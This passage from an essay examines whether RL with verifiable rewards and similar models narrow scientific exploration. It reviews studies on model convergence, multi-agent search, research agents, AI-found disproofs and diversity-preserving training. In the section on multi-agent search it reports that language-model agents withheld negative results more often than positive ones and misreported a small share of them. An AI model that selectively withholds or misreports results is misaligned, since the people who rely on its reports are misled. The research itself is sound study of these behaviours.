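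RLVR alone would not make separate models agree on one of several equally good answers. In a toy policy studied by Lochab and colleagues, training settled on whichever correct output was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one if all were equally likely. Suppose ten models each start with a 50% chance of taking either of two correct routes, and training settles each model on one at random. The chance that all ten settle on the same route is 2 × 0.5^10, or about 0.2%. If all ten instead start with a 60% chance of taking route A, they will probably all settle on A, but that agreement comes from whatever gave them the same starting preference.

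Shared text is a plausible source of that preference. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took four models from the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families and measured how similar each model's answers were to one another after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after the imitation stage, and preference training and RLVR made them only modestly more so.

To test whether imitation created the preferences, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five topics in the test. The model still clearly favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, which suggests that it had learned these preferences from its original training text. They then added one odd metaphor per topic to the training data, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich metaphor and still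 compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

The paper concludes that imitation can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one. Its results don't fully support this, since five to seven copies of an odd metaphor were enough to teach a model to use it. Large amounts of training text from another model could easily repeat that model's habits far more than seven times, so distillation remains a possible cause.

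Preference training probably also contributes. Qiu and colleagues followed two series of models through their training and found that the later stages generally made answers more similar in meaning. There is less reason to think that RLVR leads models to favour the same hypothesis. In Bao and colleagues' study, reasoning models, most of which have been through RLVR, produced hypotheses that differed more from one another than those from ordinary chat models.

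RLVR could still do harm if the models already share a most common hypothesis and training makes it more dominant. Suppose ten models each give infection as the cause of a disease 60% of the time and various rival causes the other 40%. If training raises infection to 99% in each model, the rivals fall from 40% of all answers to 1%, and most of the variety is lost. This depends on the third premise, that the narrowing reaches open questions.

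### Models that learn from one another's text

If models increasingly train on text that other models wrote, they could become more alike. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this with small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, trained each copy on its share, and had it write new text. They then pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the cycle for ten rounds.

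A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best in the first few rounds but then deteriorated quickly, while a group of sixteen began badly and improved. A group of four did best over all ten rounds, and the optimal number of models rose as the rounds went on. As in Zollman's simulations, the more varied group was slower to do well but held up better.

Each of the 16 models also trained on only a sixteenth of the text, so it made fewer updates per round. This could have slowed its decline even without any benefit from variety. Hodel and West chose how many different models to use, so their experiment shows what a lack of variety might do, not how much variety exists. The damage came from training on recycled text, and the cycles included no RLVR or preference training.

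Models can also narrow one another's output in conversation, without further training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversation soon stopped moving further in meaning from where it had begun. Reddit discussions of the same length on matched topics ranged more widely.

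Putting models from different families into one conversation did not reliably help, and neither did 12 other types of change. Reinforcement learning that rewarded variety made separate conversations less alike, but only because the models in each conversation began repeating different nonsense.

Kong and colleagues suspect the cause is that each model generates text from the conversation so far and tends to repeat whatever dominates it. A single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, which fits this explanation. They doubt that safety training or a tendency to please is the main cause, because the effect persisted in two models modified to refuse less and in one modified to be less agreeable. These modifications would not remove every effect of preference training, and they did not test RLVR as a cause.

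The conversations support the fourth premise less strongly than the word "collapse" suggests. Different models drifted in partly different directions, and a classifier could still tell which model had written a passage. The models also received no outside information, whereas models doing research together would see experimental results.

### Sixteen copies that start in the same place

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b play the collective search game that Mason and Watts had given to people. In each of 15 rounds, every copy chose a point on a 101 by 101 grid, learned its score, from 0 to 100, and saw the past choices and scores of three neighbours. The team used the eight networks from the human experiment.

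Of the copies' 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid. A single searcher loses nothing by starting there, but when 16 start there, they learn the score at only one point instead of 16. In the formula, their first choices had a correlation of 1 and counted as one choice.

Adding one sentence that told each copy to choose its first point at random raised the average score by 9.4 points. The best and worst of the eight networks differed by less than 3 points. At least one copy found a point scoring 99 or more in 25 to 54% of games without the sentence, depending on the difficulty of the map, and in 62 to 76% with it.

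A random start did not keep the copies apart for long. In later rounds, 86% of their choices were within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. By the end, the copies were typically two or three squares apart, and the people about ten. People who imitated others more also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but this link was much weaker among the copies, at 0.42 with a random start and 0.25 without.

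Groups whose networks spread information faster earned slightly more when they had the random start, as they had with people. Without the random start, the choice of network made no measurable difference, since neighbours who have all tried the same point have nothing new to share.

He and colleagues suggest that the copies may not have considered where the others would start, or may have favoured the middle of a grid. The experiment used one model, so it can't show whether training caused this or whether different models would choose the same point. But many research systems run several copies of one model, and this experiment suggests that more copies may add little variety unless someone asks for it.

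### Sharing results that rule hypotheses out

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much agents must communicate to stop wrong hypotheses from multiplying. Here, a hypothesis is a set of claims, such as which forces act on a moving object. Each hypothesis that survives a round splits into several more detailed ones. Agents test some of the claims, and a claim that fails rules out every hypothesis that contains it. Each agent can share its results with a set number of others.

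Suppose every surviving hypothesis splits into two each round, and each colleague's report has a 10% chance of ruling out a given wrong one. An agent who hears from d colleagues then has 2 × 0.9^d times as many wrong hypotheses after each round. With six colleagues, the number of wrong hypotheses grows by about 6% a round, and with seven it shrinks by about 4%. The critical number of colleagues, below which wrong hypotheses multiply faster than agents can eliminate them, is therefore between six and seven.

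Communication helps this much only when one result is evidence about many hypotheses. A wrong password guess rules out only that password, so sharing it only saves a colleague from trying the same one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory with 40 agents on three tasks, and agents that followed fixed rules came close to its predictions. They then tried four language models under three conditions. In the first, the models worked for the team and software passed on every result automatically. In the second, they worked for the team but decided what to report. In the third, they decided what to report while pursuing their own performance, and the results were similar to those in the second. The table compares the two team conditions on the task of finding which settings made an aircraft collision-avoidance program fail. It gives the critical number of colleagues, which the theory predicted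 would be 10.9.

| Model | Automatic sharing | Free sharing | Positive results shared | Negative results shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8 | 17.7 | 66% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.9 | 29.2 | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 10.5 | 12.9 | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.1 | 13.7 | 84% | 84% |

The last two columns combine all three tasks. Three of the four models withheld negative results more often than positive ones, even though negative results eliminate wrong hypotheses. They misreported at most about 1% of results. Agents needed more colleagues when their model reported less.

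The models also duplicated one another's tests. GPT-6 Luna, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, did this more as effort rose. In the aircraft task, the average number of different claims its agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, because they increasingly chose the same informative tests. Individual agents were still at least as likely to finish the search as they were at lower effort. As with the grid's centre, a choice that made sense for one agent was redundant when many made it. Duplication also makes communication less useful, since an agent learns no more from ten colleagues who report the same test than from one.

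More communication helped in these searches but could hurt Zollman's doctors because the evidence differed. In the theory, and in tests of single claims, a verdict is always correct, so sharing a failed test can remove only wrong hypotheses. A doctor's bad results may be bad luck, and sharing them can persuade everyone to give up the better treatment. Suppose tests wrongly rejected a true claim 5% of the time, and agents treated every rejection as final. A true claim would survive tests by two colleagues about 90% of the time, but tests by ten colleagues only about 60%.

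The doctors also stop producing evidence about a treatment once they stop believing in it. Zheng and colleagues' theory assumes that agents use their full budget of tests in every round, so the group keeps learning until it has ruled out the wrong hypotheses.

Withholding negative results therefore does harm when a failed test is conclusive, as when searching for a bug in a program. It could help a group that relies on a series of small clinical trials, but the group would get the same protection without hiding anything if some members kept testing.

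## What happens to research that relies on AI

The fifth premise of the worry about science is that research done with AI resembles a community that settles too early. Zollman's doctors settled too early because they chose which treatment to test based on their beliefs, and their results were noisy enough to mislead them. AI-assisted research would run the same risk if models steered what people test and the resulting evidence arrived too slowly, or had too little influence, to correct a bad choice.

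### What research agents propose

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested what research ideas AI agents suggest when they start from recent literature. They drew sets of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields and gave the titles and abstracts to five kinds of agent. The simplest asked a model for an idea. The others had the model criticise its own drafts, develop an idea in stages, simulate a dialogue between a postdoc and a student, or run a tournament between rival hypotheses. Combined with five language models, the agents produced 219,655 usable ideas.

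Tang and Yang compared these with human papers, using embeddings of each one's research question and method:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two items in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out than human papers (first row), and the gap appeared in every field except mathematics. Mixing models hardly helped, since ideas from two different models were on average 0.570 apart. That fits Bisht and colleagues' finding that asking ten models instead of one adds only a little variety.

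The second row probably exaggerates the difference. A human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited any one of the five starting papers, so a study that borrowed a statistical method from one of them would qualify even if it concerned another disease. The agents, however, were instructed to build on all the papers supplied. An idea that combines five papers will tend to fall between them, which may explain part of the gap in the first row too.

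The test in the third row provides little evidence about minority hypotheses. It gives ideas higher scores for matching the topics that most people took up a year later, so an agent that proposed neglected topics would score badly.

Some of the prompts may themselves have narrowed the ideas. The agent built as a dialogue was told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but were also the least varied of the five agents'. The same prompt included a question about which machine-learning models and datasets the project would use, even when the papers were about sociology or stem cells. That question could push ideas away from the starting papers and towards one another.

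When Tang and Yang had models label the ideas, only 10.5% contained a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. These figures don't measure how often agents offered minority hypotheses, because an agent can propose an unpopular answer to an old question. But they suggest that agents mostly keep to the questions that researchers in the field already consider important.

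RLVR does not obviously explain any of this. Llama-3.1-8B, which came out before o1, had an average distance of 0.545 between its ideas. The three newer open models produced slightly more varied ideas, with averages from 0.553 to 0.572. GPT-5.4's ideas were the least varied, at 0.518, but budget limits kept it to 2,400 runs, all starting from papers published in 2022. The five models also differ in size and in much of their other training.

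### Narrowing before RLVR existed

Agents that propose whole projects are recent, but scientists have used other kinds of AI for decades. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. It found that scientists who used AI published more, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%.

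Most of that AI was not trained with RLVR. The papers cover older machine learning and deep learning as well as recent language models. A typical tool might classify images or predict a material's properties, and would not recommend hypotheses. RLVR spread through the industry only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, too late to affect more than a small part of the record. The same timing problem applies to the changes that Bao and colleagues found in published abstracts.

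Hao and colleagues link the contraction to the availability of data, because AI-assisted work concentrates in the areas that have the most. If they are right, an AI tool can narrow what a field tests even if it suggests no hypotheses, because it makes some questions much easier to answer than others. For example, a rare disease with 200 recorded cases would lose researchers to a common one with two million. But the study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and the first group may have preferred popular, data-rich topics anyway.

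The study supports part of the fifth premise, that AI can influence what people work on, and shows that this can happen whatever the training method. A future decline in the range of research topics would therefore not, by itself, be evidence against RLVR.

### How agents treat evidence

An agent that starts from the usual hypothesis does less harm if it revises that hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B do this. The tasks came from eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents, running flame tests and measuring acidity. In others, such as simulating how a material melts, the agent mainly had to carry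 out a known procedure.

The team took a sample of the runs and had a model label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a revision and so on, along with the links between steps. The table shows how often some patterns appeared:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
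| The agent never revised a belief | 71% |
| A refutation led the agent to revise a belief | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are shares of runs, so a run in which an agent used nine results and ignored one still counts toward the 68%. The 26% may understate how often agents revised a refuted guess, because in some runs the first guess may have been right and nothing refuted it. Without figures for people doing the same tasks, it is also hard to say how the agents compare with human researchers.

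On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents still ignored evidence in 60% of runs, and the share of runs with an untested hypothesis rose to 63%. The agents' reasoning had much the same structure whether they were identifying an unknown substance or following a recipe, though a chemist would work quite differently in the two cases.

The choice of agent framework, the software around the model, made little difference. In a statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, it accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine tasks, but on identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole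 solution.

The tendency to ignore contrary results doesn't seem to come from RLVR, since GPT-4o predates o1 and the structure of the reasoning was similar in all three models. But a reward for the final answer gives a model little reason to stop, because an agent that ignores a contrary result and still guesses right gets the full reward.

Agents that ignore evidence also can't keep a useful disagreement going, as Zollman's stubborn doctors did, if they all start from the same hypothesis.

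All three models are now well behind the best. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks that included planning research projects and graphic design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

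An overall score doesn't show how a model fell short. The model might have settled on its first idea, or it might have preferred its own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of whether to replace its hypothesis with a colleague's. The tasks and standards also come from a single organisation.

### Accepted assumptions that AI overturned

In the autumn of 2026, AI helped overturn several working assumptions of theoretical computer science, which suggests that it can do more than repeat what a field already believes.

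The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could bring the exponent below 2. According to a similar hypothesis, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. Claude discovered the algorithm, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths, and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm.

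There had been close to a consensus that both hypotheses were true. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reproduces a draft that Gasarch had written two years earlier. In the draft, Gasarch called both hypotheses widely believed and explained why he believed them too. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence.

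Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how the belief had grown stronger. Researchers had shown that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and for shortest paths. Nobody could solve either of those faster, so many came to see the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Fast ways of multiplying matrices seemed unlikely to help, because they compute every entry of the result and this problem needs only a few. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried and failed to adapt such methods using other algebraic identities. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

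This looks a little like the doctors' mistake. Each failure made the hypothesis seem safer and another attempt seem less worthwhile, while a usable ingredient was in the literature for 45 years. The difference is that some experts, including these two, had kept trying.

Three weeks later, OpenAI released a disproof of another assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, says that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October 2026. By 28 October, Anthropic had released its own paper, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof designed to be simpler.

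The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was a different case, because there was no consensus to overturn. It concerns polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes in any number of dimensions. It said that one could walk along the edges from any corner to any other in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers expected it to be true and others false, and that most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, says that the online collaboration he ran on it in 2010 set out to prove or disprove it.

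OpenAI's disproof therefore settled an open dispute. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of another conjecture from Kalai's collaborations, about patterns called sunflowers in collections of sets. The models could evidently prove conjectures as well as disprove them.

In one case, AI supplied a possibility that an expert had not considered. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch recalls expecting either a faster method or a long period without one, which would have made him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible exponent. It had not occurred to him that someone might prove this, as OpenAI did in November.

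These cases refute the strong claim that models trained to give checkable answers can only defend the majority view. They are weaker evidence of how willing the models are to believe a minority view. A model could have given the 3SUM hypothesis a 95% chance of being true and still found the algorithm, if someone asked it to look. That would be pursuit without acceptance, in the terms used earlier. Failures are much less visible than successes, so the cases don't show how often models overlook an unpopular approach. Mathematics is also the subject where RLVR should help most, since a program can check the result.

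### Why a proof can win at once

Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof when she accepted that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was false. She believed it because OpenAI had supplied a certificate from Lean, which checks every step of a proof mechanically. Someone who had expected the conjecture to be true would have had just as much reason to change their mind.

By Bayes' rule, prior opinion matters little in such a case. Suppose a field gives a hypothesis a 1% chance, or odds of 99 to 1 against. If a checked proof is a million times more likely to appear when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, the proof moves the odds to about 10,000 to 1 in favour. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they care about. For the exponential-time hypothesis, for example, the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does.

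Now suppose that only experiments can settle the question, and that each one favours the hypothesis 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A favourable result multiplies the odds by 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The odds pass even once favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by 12. If the hypothesis is true, reaching that lead takes an average of 60 experiments, or 30 years at two experiments a year.

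Somebody has to run the first experiment on a minority hypothesis while nearly everyone else thinks the hypothesis is false. If people test only what they consider likely, nobody runs that experiment. A proof avoids this problem because a single person or model can find it without persuading anyone beforehand.

A proof can also settle differences that experiments would struggle to detect, such as the tiny one between the treatments in Zollman's simulations. The improvement on 3SUM is similarly slight, but it completely refutes the hypothesis. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent by 0.0008 removes about 1% of the steps, and the new algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving.

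Testing examples might never have shown that the Hirsch conjecture is false. Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

Fast proof checking removes one cause of lock-in, weak and misleading evidence, but not the other, a lack of people looking for a proof. If every researcher and every model had ignored the old identity, no one would have disproved the 3SUM hypothesis, however quickly Lean could have checked a disproof.

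### Whether ideas are the scarce thing

People who worry about narrowing assume that science suffers when models propose fewer kinds of hypothesis. It might suffer little if laboratories already have far more ideas than they can test.

An AI model can write a hypothesis in seconds, while an experiment may take months. Tang and Yang's agents wrote an average of about 1,400 ideas for each research area, far more than most laboratories could test. As AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck is likely to move to later stages such as testing and checking. This applies less where a program can do the testing, because checking can then speed up too.

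A long list of hypotheses may still lack variety. Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests a year and has 20 hypotheses waiting, two of them minority views. If it chooses at random, it will test one minority hypothesis a year on average. Now suppose a model adds 80 more hypotheses, all variations on the leading theory. Nobody has rejected the two minority hypotheses, and they are still on the list, but the laboratory will now test one of them only about once every five years. This can happen even if the model assesses them fairly whenever someone asks.

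Real laboratories don't choose at random, so the outcome depends on how they rank the list. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, a preference that would make the crowding worse. A laboratory that reserved two of its ten tests for minority hypotheses would avoid the crowding.

So if ideas are plentiful, a model's narrow range of suggestions matters less, and its influence over which ideas people test matters more. Tang and Yang measured the suggestions. None of these studies tracked which hypotheses on a laboratory's list people tested after AI arrived, which is the most important evidence missing for the fifth premise.

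### Fast, slow and contested checking

The premise fits some fields much better than others, and the difference depends mainly on how people find out that they are wrong.

The concern about narrowing applies least to mathematics, theoretical computer science and much of programming. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, notes that claims are easiest to audit when a verifier judges them instead of the model itself. A proof checker is the clearest example. Program tests are nearly as quick, although a program can pass its tests and still contain a mistake. In these subjects, a narrow model may delay a discovery by neglecting a promising approach, but it can't sustain a false conjecture once someone has disproved it. Models also let researchers try many approaches with little effort, and the events of autumn 2026 suggest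 that so far this has mattered more than any narrowing.

The premise fits best where testing a hypothesis is slow and the results are noisy, as in much of medicine, ecology and the study of ageing. A drug that prevents heart attacks over ten years takes about ten years to test, whether a person or an AI proposed it. Few groups can afford such a trial, so only a handful of hypotheses get one, and an unlucky result may end the search. If companies let similar models choose which candidates to test, the field could resemble Zollman's community of doctors, who learn only about the treatments that the leading opinion favours.

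Automation could move some subjects out of this group. Ding and colleagues cite a mobile robot that searched on its own for better photocatalysts, which use light to drive chemical reactions. The mixtures it searched varied in ten ways. When a robot can run hundreds of experiments quickly, testing an unlikely mixture takes little time, and a mistaken early favourite misleads researchers for less time. Automation doesn't help when outcomes take years to appear.

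In other fields, people can get results quickly but disagree about what they mean. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that its success depended on identifying them correctly, which later scrutiny called into question. In much of social science, researchers argue over whether a survey question measures what it is supposed to. Doctors who saw bacteria in stomachs could likewise explain them away as a consequence of ulcers.

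Running more experiments is a weaker remedy here, especially if a model also judges the results. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Outsiders often can't check the judgement either. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% had publicly available random seeds or logs, which are needed to reproduce a run. A model that favours the leading hypothesis could therefore propose it and interpret ambiguous results as support for it, while other researchers might lack the records to challenge that interpretation.

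## Ways to keep alternative hypotheses in play

If similar models choose what a field tests and judge the results, someone has to deliberately keep alternative hypotheses under consideration. Developers can change how they train a model, users can change how they work with it, and funders can change how a field divides its tests among hypotheses. Results for the training methods are the most precise, but nearly all come from problems with known answers.

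### Extra credit for rare approaches

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, changed how GRPO divides credit among correct answers, to reduce the advantage of common approaches.

The model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program marks each right or wrong. A larger model from the same family then reads all eight and clusters those that share a high-level idea, ignoring differences in wording and algebra. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two answers that use the quadratic formula go in the same cluster even if they lay out the steps differently, while an answer that factors the equation goes in another. Training then divides each answer's usual credit by f^α, where f is the size of its cluster and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

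Suppose five answers are correct by route A, one is correct by route B, and two are wrong. Standard GRPO gives each correct answer a credit of 0.58, so A's total is 2.89 and B's is 0.58. With α = 1, each answer by route A gets 0.12, and each route's total is 0.58. With α = 0.5, A's total is 1.29, a little over twice B's.

The method therefore rewards different approaches, not different wording, as long as the judging model sorts the answers correctly. The table shows pass@k for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over all values of k up to 256:

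| Test | Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Extra credit for rare approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 30.2% | 27.3% | 33.5% |
| Expert-level maths | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Olympiad physics | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Medical diagnosis | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

Hu and colleagues also report that their model covered more of the solution strategies people had identified, which pass@k doesn't measure. The gain was smallest in diagnosis, the task most like choosing between hypotheses, although all the models soon reached high accuracy there.

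The formula can disadvantage minority views because it divides penalties as well as credit. If four wrong answers share a common mistake and a fifth is wrong in an unusual way, then with α = 1 the fifth receives four times the penalty of each of the others. The method also measures rarity only among the answers to a single problem, and it can't promote an approach that appears in none of the eight answers.

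### Penalties and stored answers

A developer can protect approaches that training might otherwise remove by comparing the model with the version it started from. Li and colleagues, who object to the usual KL penalty, first sample the starting model eight times on each question. On questions it nearly always gets right, training gives no reward and only penalises the model for moving away from the starting model's correct answers. On the rest, training rewards correct answers and applies no penalty.

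They tested this on writing database queries, with a model of 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of results come from the test that matches the training data, and the last from a related test:

| Training | Accuracy with one answer | pass@16 | pass@16, related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Penalty on the 2,248 questions already mastered | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
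| Reward and penalty on all 8,958 questions | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

Protecting a quarter of the questions gave better results than GRPO in every column. Protecting all of them kept the most range but gave the least accurate single answers of the three trained models. The penalty can also preserve skills outside the training subject. After GRPO training on database queries, the model's average score on six maths tests fell from 60.4% to 52.4%, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. With one version of the penalty, the score after training was 61.0%.

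Replay is a more direct method that stores correct answers during training and trains on them again later. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that a stored example can still raise a solution's probability when the solution has become too rare to appear in new samples.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports 900 simulated training runs in which two sets of correct answers earned the same reward. In 92.4% of runs, one set soon became so rare that an average batch contained less than one example from it. Only 2.6% of those sets recovered within the next 200 updates.

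Li, Galhotra and Cardie sample 128 answers to each problem from the starting model and store up to three correct ones that differ most by embedding. Training replays a stored answer only when the model has become less likely to write it than the starting model was. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this recovered about 40% of the variety in equations that GRPO had removed, and average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 41.2%. But they measured variety by equations, wording and embeddings, and Lee and colleagues found that a model can keep its variety of wording and equations while losing variety in its approaches to a problem.

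*DyJR* (2026) provides better evidence on variety of approaches. Its method stores correct answers from the last eight training steps and penalises the model when it becomes much less likely to write them. A separate model sorted 16 answers to each of 50 maths problems by approach. The starting model used at least two approaches on 78% of the problems, the GRPO-trained model on 12%, and the DyJR-trained model on 58%. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 18.6% for the starting model, 29.8% with GRPO and 34.1% with DyJR, so here the extra variety did not make the model less accurate.

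These counts include coherent approaches that led to wrong answers, so some of the starting model's variety may have been error. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes two measures that count only correct answers. The first is the expected number of different strategies among the correct answers in k samples. If a model gives four correct answers, three using strategy A and one using strategy B, then two of them chosen at random contain 1.5 strategies on average, while pass@2 is 1. The second is the share of the starting model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces.

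All these methods need a checker to decide which answers to preserve. A developer could reward varied hypotheses on questions that science has since settled, but on an open question nobody knows which rare answer is correct. The studies did not test whether a model that retains more ways to solve equations also proposes more possible causes of a disease.

### Using an earlier copy of a model

The 2026 blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes that developers keep copies of a model from before and after each major kind of training and test which is best at open-ended work. Its author suspects that heavy RLVR makes a model produce fewer distinct ideas and admit less uncertainty. That would matter most in philosophy, where a good reply to "Which moral theory is correct?" may explain why the question is unsettled.

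The post also gives reasons for doubt. Research requires checking steps and sustaining long arguments, and RLVR seems to improve both. Training may also have made some ideas less likely without removing them, in which case better sampling could recover them from the finished model. The author suggests that one model could generate ideas and another could try to refute them. In Zhou and Li's experiments on number puzzles, a copy of the model saved earlier in training found more solutions than a later copy but was usually wrong, which supports this division of labour.

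A copy of a model saved just before RLVR might not give much more varied answers than the finished model. The Olmo 3 models lost most of their variety before RLVR began, when they learned to imitate other models' answers. The author knows of no evaluation that compares copies of a model on conceptual work, so the proposal is still untested. Testing it would be fairly easy, because developers probably already save such copies in case a training run stops.

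### Agents that question assumptions

Users who can't change a model's training can still change its instructions and the setting it works in. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested this in Station, a simulated research community of six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. Each new agent spends its first 20 rounds alone, so it can develop a direction before it sees the others' ideas.

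Every 50 rounds, each agent must respond to a randomly chosen prompt. Under one of these prompts, the agent should review its work as an outside expert would, list up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on without question, and try to challenge at least one of them by experiment. A supervising agent also makes the others stay with their chosen direction for at least 60 rounds, but it may not suggest directions.

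Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions from three published papers and withheld the findings. Station recovered an average of 62.7% of the findings, while two other research systems recovered between 14% and 21%. On one question, removing both the prompts and the supervisor lowered recovery from 75.8% to 57.9%.

These results don't show that the prompt about assumptions works, because the experiment removed it together with the supervisor and the other prompts. After 71.7% of the reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction, so the main effect may have been persistence. All the outside criticism also came from one model, since GPT-5.5 wrote every reflection, whichever model the agent normally used. Recovering what human researchers had found is a test of how well agents do research, not of how willing they are to pursue minority hypotheses.

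Training can also teach a model to question assumptions. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research proposals from the titles of US government grants. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive part of research that comes before formal testing. At each step, the model can search the literature, simulate a debate, write, or take an action called "spark", in which it identifies an assumption, reverses it and builds an idea on the result. It also chooses how far each spark departs from convention. A mild spark challenges a detail of the proposal, and a strong one challenges something the whole field assumes.

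The training used GRPO, but the reward was an equal mix of distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance, as judged by another model. Kargupta and colleagues sorted the finished proposals into seven kinds of research idea. The effective number of kinds rose from 5.2 for the original model to 6.6 after training. A version trained with the same reward and actions, but without the choice of how far to depart from convention, reached 6.2. A version whose only control over creativity was the sampling temperature reached 5.5.

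So reinforcement learning can widen the range of a model's output when unfamiliar ideas earn a higher reward. But the count covers proposals on hundreds of different topics, so it doesn't show that the model offers more rival answers to one question. The study also estimated impact with a model that predicts citations, because nobody has carried out the proposals. And a model used as a judge may pass on its own preferences. The blog post about earlier copies describes the same danger in training on an AI's opinion of philosophy.

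Adding a reward for each reasoning step made individual proposals more original but narrowed their range, lowering the effective number of kinds of proposal to 6.0.

### Keeping a scientific community undecided for long enough

Even if each scientist or model has a favourite hypothesis, a community can still test several. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare ways of delaying agreement that have worked in simulations, and ask which of them real communities should use:

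| What delays agreement | Main cost | Their view |
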